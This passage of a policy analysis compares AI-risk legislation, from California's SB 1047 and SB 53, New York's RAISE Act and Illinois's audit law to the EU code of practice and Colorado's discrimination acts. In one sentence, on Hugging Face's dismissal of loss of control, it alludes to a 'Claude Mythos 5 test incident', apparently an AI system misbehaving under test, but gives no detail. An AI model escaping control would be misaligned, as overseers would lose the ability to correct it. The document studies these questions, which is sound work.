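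California's legislative staff list the organisations that take a position on each bill. The table draws on the State Assembly's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 and on the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The four laboratories' 2024 positions come from *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024).

| Group | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
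|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | For | For |
| Unions | One for | Three for |
| Child-safety groups | Not listed | Several for |
| Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group | For, if amended | For |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Against | Against, unless amended |
| Anthropic | Measured support, after amendments | For |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | Against | Not listed |

The opponents of SB 1047 included associations of land-title companies, fuel retailers and contractors who put up traffic barriers. None of these businesses trains frontier models, so on Schattschneider's account of conflict, a bill about catastrophe should give them no reason to fight. They probably joined because the Chamber of Commerce organised a joint letter, so an established business coalition can widen a conflict to firms that the bill would not affect. By 2025 the number of organisations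 that opposed the frontier bill, or wanted it changed, had fallen from 21 to nine.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, a size no public model had reached. The bill would have required developers to secure such a model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol before training it. After training, the developer would have had to assess the model and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to check who their customers were.

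The June 2024 version of SB 1047 defined critical harm more broadly than SB 53 later defined catastrophic risk. Its damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's, and cyberattack losses could come from "multiple related incidents". A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The California State Assembly analysis called the bill's duties "not onerous" and the bare minimum.

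In August Wiener dropped the new agency that would have enforced the bill, lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care", and limited what the attorney general could do before a harm occurred. Anthropic had suggested some of these amendments and became more supportive once he adopted them, according to Fortune (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed. The changes disappointed some people who had liked the original bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, compared the weaker enforcement to letting the state sue an offshore driller for negligence only after the oil spill. They run the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure about AI training data.

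The two sides disagreed about policy core beliefs as well as details. Anthropic told legislators that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted that the market or Congress would address it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on an open model that its developer might have to shut down. Yoshua Bengio answered that a dangerous open model could do irreversible harm. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected to the bill's definition of risk, saying that it covered "hypothetical" risks when discrimination, deepfakes and job losses were demonstrable. Wiener replied that other bills covered those harms.

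Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. These criteria are similar to those behind the EU's high-risk list and come from the present-harm side of the debate. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

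### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Li had been one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, so a report under her name was hard for industry to dismiss. The group fairly closely resembles Sabatier's prestigious forum. In June 2025 it recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around its report.

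SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, a written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It had no release ban, shutdown requirement, customer checks or oversight board. Wiener instead required a public report on each new model and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

A second round of cuts followed in early September, days before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them as concessions to the opposition:

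- Wiener removed the independent audits, which were due to start in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors, including outside testers, lost whistleblower protection.

Learning can explain why the second bill relied on disclosure, but not all of the September cuts. The working group had favoured independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm can build a risky model. Wiener dropped the audits and raised the size threshold anyway. It is unclear who asked for which change. San Francisco Public Press requested records of his contacts with industry, but legislative officials declined to release them.

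The signed law also fits poorly with Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had objected to judging models by size, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. Like SB 1047, it applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. The duties and fines changed far more between the two bills than the harm they covered, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more than the objections in the veto message. Newsom could fairly answer that a disclosure law gathers the evidence he had found missing.

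Anthropic now supported SB 53 outright. In its letter, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did. The business associations changed their position less. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a "paperwork error", wanted 60 days to correct mistakes, and complained that the revenue test would exempt risky small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Parents' groups, the Transparency Coalition and Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families, joined the supporters.

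### New York retreats and Illinois keeps an audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. In December she crossed out the text and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

The sponsors won a few things back, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe it has happened, and a new state office will oversee developers. Safety plans must explain how a company will "handle" its risks, not just how it will "approach" them, as Hochul had proposed. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on training cost.

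| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | In the bill as introduced | No | From 2028 |
| Report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of training cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

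SB 1047 applied only to models costing over $100 million, so its maximum first fine would have been at least $10 million in most cases. The enacted laws are much closer to one another than to the earlier bills. They still require developers to plan for catastrophe, but unlike those bills, they don't let officials stop a release.

Public support did little to protect the original RAISE Act. San Francisco Public Press reports that 73 of 79 letters to legislators backed the bill and that polls put support among New Yorkers at 84 percent. Its article is openly critical of the companies and focuses on lobbying and money. One group linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the bill, and Hochul raised funds in San Francisco with the help of people whose organisations opposed it. But supporters also raised money for her, including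 nearly $250,000 for her re-election at an October dinner that Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, co-hosted with AI experts.

Industry pressure may not fully explain Hochul's approach to the RAISE Act. According to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, she went further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, and the group had preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's. SB 53's text was probably the safest choice for her, since another Democratic governor had just signed it, and using it answered the complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

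Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped. TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. It passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, all Republican, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Unlike legislators in the earlier fights, the Illinois sponsors could also point to the skill of Anthropic's Mythos at cyberattacks.

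The audit may have survived partly because it checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" and notes that some existing plans are too vague to audit at all. A large laboratory that already publishes such a plan would probably pay little extra, so the law is weaker evidence against the business-interests explanation than it first appeared.

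### Do companies promote catastrophe to avoid other rules?

Many critics think AI companies like talk of catastrophe because it keeps legislators away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he argues that AI executives point to larger future dangers, which make today's harms seem minor and their own expertise seem indispensable. He notes that even the nuclear industry never advertised its product as a threat to civilisation.

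His evidence is mostly the timing of events. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, executives including Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and none of them paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

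This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with executives being sincerely worried and unwilling to stop alone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. The EU ended 2023 with more duties on the makers of large models than the Commission had proposed, so any plan to escape regulation had worked poorly there. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives ever met to agree on such a plan.

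Companies' positions on bills are better evidence than their speeches of whether they promoted fears of catastrophe to avoid other rules. If they did, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which covered only catastrophic harms, but most of the affected developers fought it. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business groups and think tanks asked Newsom for a veto, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and recommended laws against people who misuse AI. Lofgren made a similar argument, and Newsom mentioned in his veto message that he had just signed over a dozen bills on known risks. In California in 2024, opponents used present harms as a reason to reject a law on catastrophe, the opposite of what AlgorithmWatch describes.

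The federal record also counts against the strong version of the charge. The most sweeping attempt to remove present-harm laws was the 2025 moratorium, and its sponsors offered no rules on catastrophic risk in exchange. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules on catastrophic risk but would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. A company using catastrophic risk to get rid of present-harm laws would presumably have proposed overriding those state laws too.

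A weaker version of the charge holds up better. The economist Bruce Yandle described it in 1983 with his model of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and neither group had to lie or even talk to the other. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI. In his version, the Baptists were worried researchers and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted protection from competitors. Andreessen has a stake too, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and both criticized SB 1047 and lobbied on it.

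On this model, a frontier law should burden its corporate supporters less than their competitors. Anthropic's letter partly fits, because it praised SB 53 for creating "a level playing field" on which competitors could not save money by disclosing less. But start-ups fall below the revenue threshold, so the law does not keep them out of the market, and Charlie Bullock pointed out that xAI meets it with a cursory safety plan. Any bootleggers here have gained very little so far. It seems more likely that Anthropic and, later, OpenAI expected some regulation and backed a kind they could accept.

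Business associations have opposed both kinds of rules. In California, technology trade groups fought the stricter bill on children's chatbots as well as the bills on frontier AI. Firms generally resist costs, which is enough to explain this opposition without the theory that talk of catastrophe is a distraction.

### Amodei's proposals and the reply

The argument became fiercer in 2026, when Anthropic asked for rules much stricter than the ones it already followed. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted compulsory technical testing of frontier models, similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and acknowledged that his calls for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.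 The term normally means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, but critics here mean that a company is helping to write rules for its own benefit.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

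In October a bill drafted by Anthropic leaked, and both sides attacked it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover far smaller firms (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

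Amodei published a fuller plan on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- outside testing and auditing;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit on AI that helps to build better AI;
- government power to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

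Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some safety researchers thought the plan was too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate that the wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part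 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and preferred to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Whether the plan would benefit Anthropic depends on the provision. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, since its competitors can use the time to catch up. Sacks has a point about resident evaluators and repeated audits, which a rich company could afford more easily than a new one. It would be easier to argue that the plan is regulatory capture if the rules reached small firms, which was his real objection to the October threshold. A higher threshold would address much of that objection without changing the harm the bill targets.

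The safety side is also less united than it was over SB 1047. Its members agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about whether AI companies can prevent one in time. This disagreement is over a policy core belief, so Sabatier's framework implies that compromise on it will be much harder than on an audit date.

### Agreeing on a bill without agreeing on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people worried about present AI systems and people worried about future ones could work together by supporting the same policies for different reasons. They borrowed the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases where judges agree on a decision but not on the principle behind it, as they often do. One of their examples was protecting public debate from AI-driven manipulation,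 a goal that matters both to campaigners concerned about today's elections and to people who think a confused society will handle advanced AI badly. Stix and Maas feared that a public quarrel would weaken both camps just as governments were starting to make AI policy.

The supporters of SB 53 came close to this. A union can back whistleblower protection because it protects workers, and a safety researcher can back it because staff may be the first to notice a dangerous model. One sponsor, Encode Justice, has worked on both kinds of AI risk. It began in 2020 with a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, the kind of program ProPublica had tested in Florida. Four years later it sponsored SB 1047.

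But the agreement added no rule on a present harm to SB 53. Child-safety groups got their chatbot law through a separate bill, and the alliance did not bring back the broad duty on algorithmic discrimination that Colorado repealed. A parents' group or a union gives up very little by supporting a frontier bill. A duty to test hiring software for bias, however, would bring employers and insurers into the fight, so a safety organisation might reasonably hesitate to tie its bill to that duty. A shared bill therefore tends to contain what each partner can easily accept.

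Opponents can make the same kind of agreement. The eight signatories of the 2024 veto request said they came "from across the ideological spectrum". They included the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that presents itself as centre-left. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one partly because opponents only have to agree that they want a veto, while supporters have to agree on a text.

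### Parties and election money

Party has mattered little to the frontier bills in state legislatures. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0. The sharpest disagreement over SB 1047 was among Democrats. Wiener wrote the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, joined Lofgren in criticising it.

Consumer protection is more partisan. In a 2024 study in *Business and Politics*, Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues examined state legislators' votes on AI bills and found that Democrats and more liberal members were more likely to support strong consumer-protection requirements. Votes can understate such divisions, because a bill that splits the parties often never reaches the floor, and a bill may pass almost unanimously only because its sponsor has already removed whatever people objected to. Still, the difference fits events at the federal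 level, where Trump attacked Colorado's discrimination law by name in his December 2025 order, while the two parties in Congress have negotiated over catastrophic risk.

Both sides of the frontier debate have put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). According to WRVO (2025), the group ran an advertisement against RAISE warning that a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules would crush innovation. It also set out to defeat Bores in his run for Congress. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, according to San Francisco Public Press. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures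 date from early in the election year, so they understate the final totals.

The spending doesn't always match company positions. Brockman helped fund a group that attacked New York's bill, and within months OpenAI was supporting a similar bill in Illinois that also required an audit. It is also unclear what the spending achieved. Hochul weakened RAISE while Leading the Future was advertising against it, but she was also working from a text that California had already adopted. The attack on Bores may matter more for its effect on other legislators. A state senator who wants to sponsor an audit requirement or a release ban in 2027 now has to consider that a national committee might spend millions against them, a risk that sponsors of deepfake laws have hardly had to think about.

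## What happens to a risk definition after enactment

After a bill passes, officials must still set dates for it to take effect and decide what its vague phrases mean, which gives companies and campaigners who lost the vote another chance to influence the law. In the EU, experts spent most of a year deciding which harms count as systemic risk under the AI Act, and they dropped discrimination from the mandatory list. The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk uses. Colorado's legislators replaced their act on AI discrimination before any company had to comply with it.

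### Drafting the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the list of those risks to a code of practice. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

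Independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Around 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and government representatives took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

For each harm on the mandatory list, the final code requires a company to write scenarios of how the harm could come about, test the model, estimate the risk and decide before release whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

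The table shows how each of the four versions treats ten risks. The first two drafts date from 14 November and 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). "To consider" means a company must think about the risk but may conclude it is not systemic.

| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
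|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattack | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| AI that automates AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
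| **Discrimination** | **Mandatory** | **Mandatory** | **Optional** | **To consider** |
| Privacy | Optional | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | Absent, with a question to readers | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Environment | Optional | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | To consider |

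Under the third draft, a company would have had to take up a risk from the secondary list if it could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The company would have made both judgements itself, so "optional" only slightly overstates its freedom.

### How discrimination lost its place

The first draft's list of risks included "large-scale illegal discrimination". CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, wanted "large-scale" and "illegal" removed. It argued that discrimination against a small minority may never look large, and that nobody yet knew how courts would apply equality law to these models. It also thought the list already favoured "catastrophic" risks whose likelihood was unclear.

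*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) kept both adjectives and described two ways a model could cause the harm: many organisations might use it for high-stakes decisions, or developers might build products on it that inherit its bias.

Three months later the same group moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". According to the explanatory notes in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it did this partly to limit the mandatory list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It also considered some of the dropped risks serious but "better addressed" by the act's chapters on AI systems and by other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

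The second reason is the view that employers, or the firms that sell them hiring software, control the harm because they decide what a model is used for, and that the rules should therefore apply to them. In Stone's terms, the drafters had moved responsibility downstream.

A third reason was probably that companies could refuse to sign, so the drafters had to consider what companies would accept. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant at a drafting workshop spoke of needing to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

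The change affected more than the list, because companies had to define levels of danger, including an unacceptable one, only for the mandatory risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT compares these levels to red lines and regrets that there would be none for fundamental rights. Outside assessors would have had to examine only the risks a company had selected, so they would have had no duty to object if it had left out discrimination.

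### The dispute over "specific to"

Critics based their legal case on two passages of the AI Act. Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110, part of the preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT accused the drafters of adding a second test to the requirement that a model be powerful enough to fall under the rules. Under the second test, a risk counts only if it comes from whatever makes the model more advanced than others, so discrimination does not count if an older model would have discriminated too.

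Some of the people who negotiated the act agreed with the critics. In a letter of 25 March 2025 to the Commission, they argued that a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach, according to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. Caroli, a former parliamentary adviser on the act, and her co-authors give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 apparently used too little computing power for the act to presume systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its number of users. DeepSeek could then have signed the code and ignored R1's bias, even though R1's reach was the reason for regulating it.

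The drafters have a reasonable case on the wording of Article 3(65) alone. The definition starts with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and mentions reach and fundamental rights only afterwards, to describe the impact such a risk must have. But Recital 110 would make little sense if discrimination could never qualify. A recital guides interpretation without creating duties, so the most natural reading is that discrimination counts when it comes from something only advanced models do. This can happen, as research cited by CDT found that larger language models could understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers.

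The argument that other laws would deal with the problem was weaker. CDT pointed out that a product built on a systemic-risk model may not be on the high-risk list. If it is, its provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by supplying technical information, and those may not include bias in someone else's model. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The code also let model providers withhold their methods for detecting bias from the firms that were supposed to deal with it.

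Organizations on both sides of the AI risk debate signed the joint letter. They included the children's charity 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, but also The Future Society, which works mainly on the governance of advanced AI.

Others objected that the mandatory list was too long. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted only cyberattack as a risk that developers could measure and reduce. The company, which hosts open models, called loss of control closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard, and suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list. Its dismissal of loss of control looks worse after the Claude Mythos 5 test incident of July 2026. Hugging Face also worried about cost, and that concern is harder to dismiss because small open developers can't easily run studies of biological weapons.

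### What the final code requires on fundamental rights

The final code partly reversed the third draft. Four risks stayed mandatory, but a company must now also list other risks that its model could pose. The list must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The company must then analyse these risks and identify which are systemic. Samwald and colleagues added two examples that earlier drafts had not named, public mental health and the concentration of power. They also told companies to look for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

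The drafters kept the disputed test, however. Under the final text, a link to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, while a model's reach only "contributes". A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can decide that its model's bias is nothing new and assess it no further. If it decides otherwise, it must assess discrimination as fully as it would the risk from biological weapons.

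Discrimination also appears elsewhere in the code. A company must consider "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of other risks, and the mandatory entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics such as race or sex. Neither provision is much help to someone rejected by a hiring tool.

Most large American developers signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Less than a year later, xAI sued to stop Colorado's discrimination act. A company can evidently accept one definition of AI risk and challenge the other in court, although the two texts also differ in cost and legal force.

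### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

In March 2025 the drafters relied on the act's rules for AI systems to deal with discrimination. Those rules were due to apply to hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the Council agreed on a version of the proposal in May 2026.

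| Rule | Original date | Date under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
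| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The Commission wanted the delay mainly because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance, and several governments had not yet named their regulators. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for.

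This explanation is believable but incomplete. The code of practice was also late, with the final text published in July 2025 instead of by the act's 2 May deadline, but the EU kept the August 2025 start for general-purpose models. It could do so partly because a few dozen experts can finish a code faster than standards bodies can agree on rules for eight areas of life. Business groups had also been asking for a pause, and European leaders had become much more worried about competitiveness since the act was passed.

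The delay will affect some systems for longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when the rules take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A vendor that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep it outside the rules for years, as long as the customer is a private employer and the design doesn't change significantly.

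The new ban shows that the EU was still concerned with present harms. Around New Year 2026, users of X used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. Parliament and the Council then added the ban to a package meant to reduce regulation. Like the American deepfake laws, the ban protects identifiable victims and costs most businesses nothing.

Biased decisions did not get the same treatment. The code left them largely to the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed 14 months later. Existing equality and data-protection law still applies, so a European applicant can complain about a discriminatory rejection. But the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test the hiring tool for bias before selling it.

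### Colorado's two acts, duty by duty

Colorado's first act, SB 24-205, faced objections from the start. In his signing statement in May 2024, Governor Jared Polis objected that discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of an AI system regardless of intent. He was wrong to suggest that existing law never does this, since American employment law has long covered some unintentional discrimination. But he was objecting to the act's causal story as well as its paperwork. The act treated biased software as what Stone calls inadvertence, and Polis was more comfortable punishing intent.

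Colorado's governor asked the legislature to amend the state's AI act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed in 2025. In a special session that August, they could not agree on how developers and the companies that use their software should share liability, so they postponed the act to 30 June 2026. The governor's working group then wrote the text that became SB 26-189.

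| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Nobody |
| Give deployers information about the system | Yes, including discrimination risks | Yes, including intended uses and limits |
| Run a risk-management programme | Deployers | Nobody |
| Assess the system's impact | Every year and after major changes | No |
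| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell people that software plays a part in the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, on request |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
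| Start date | 1 February, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The 2024 act also exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties, under certain conditions. It therefore covered less than its opponents sometimes suggested, though still far more than any frontier law.

xAI sued in April 2026, after the replacement text was public, arguing that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change its models' output, in breach of the First Amendment. The Justice Department challenged the exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination for software used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, arguing that it treated people unequally. Both complaints presented the act's measures against discrimination as a source of injury. The legislature replaced the act within weeks, before any court had ruled on either argument.

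### One rejected applicant

Suppose a 55-year-old accountant in Denver applies for a job at a hospital with 400 employees. Nobody intended to disadvantage older applicants, but the hospital's software gives lower scores to people with very long work histories, a fairly good proxy for age, and the hospital rejects her.

As an individual, she has lost little under the 2026 act. As the 2024 act would have done, it requires the hospital to tell her that software was involved and give her the main reasons for the decision, and it lets her correct errors in her data and appeal to a person. Neither act lets her sue for a violation.

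The two acts differ mainly in what would have happened before she applied. The 2024 act required the vendor and the hospital to take reasonable care against discrimination. The hospital's yearly assessment would have had to examine whether the software posed a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and a competent assessment might well have found that the program marked down older people. If it had, the hospital would have had to tell the attorney general. The 2026 act doesn't require anyone to check for this. The person who reviews her rejection will probably see only her application, and a low score for a long career may seem unfortunate but not suspicious. The reviewer might even give her the job but leave the program unchanged for the next applicant of her age.

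An applicant can still use ordinary discrimination law. A man who said that more than 100 employers had rejected him sued Workday, the vendor of their screening tools, in federal court. In May 2025 a judge allowed his age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other older applicants. But a claim about unintentional discrimination usually depends on statistics about how a tool treats different groups. The 2024 act would have required companies to produce some of those statistics and give them to the attorney general on request, but not to applicants.

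So the legislature changed its definition of the problem as well as the cost of compliance. It went from defining the problem in 2024 as software treating groups unequally to defining it in 2026 as people not knowing how software judged them and being unable to contest the result. The new definition also concerns present harm and addresses a real complaint, but a company can comply fully while its software continues to discriminate.

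### Why the discrimination rules gave way

The number of firms affected explains both retreats fairly well, since employers, banks and hospitals have trade associations in every capital. According to Hugging Face, the EU code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The number of firms also explains why the remaining present-harm rules survived, since the EU's new ban on sexual-image tools and most American deepfake laws affect very few legitimate businesses.

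It fails for the code of practice. Under every draft, the same handful of companies would have assessed both weapons and discrimination, under the same act and on the same schedule, but assessing discrimination still stopped being mandatory. Because these conditions stayed the same, the case comes close to isolating the effect of a definition.

Compliance costs did change slightly, however. Large developers already had safety frameworks covering weapons and cyberattacks, so a duty to assess those risks added little work, while a mandatory assessment of discrimination would have been new. The signatories of the joint letter found that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices.

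But existing practice can't explain the whole list. Manipulation stayed mandatory even though Google, for example, did not add it to its own framework until September 2025. The drafters' definition also seems to have had an influence, since they could argue that persuading millions of people takes an advanced model, whereas a crude one can discriminate. It is unclear how far they believed this legal argument and how far they used it as a convenient reason to shorten the list.

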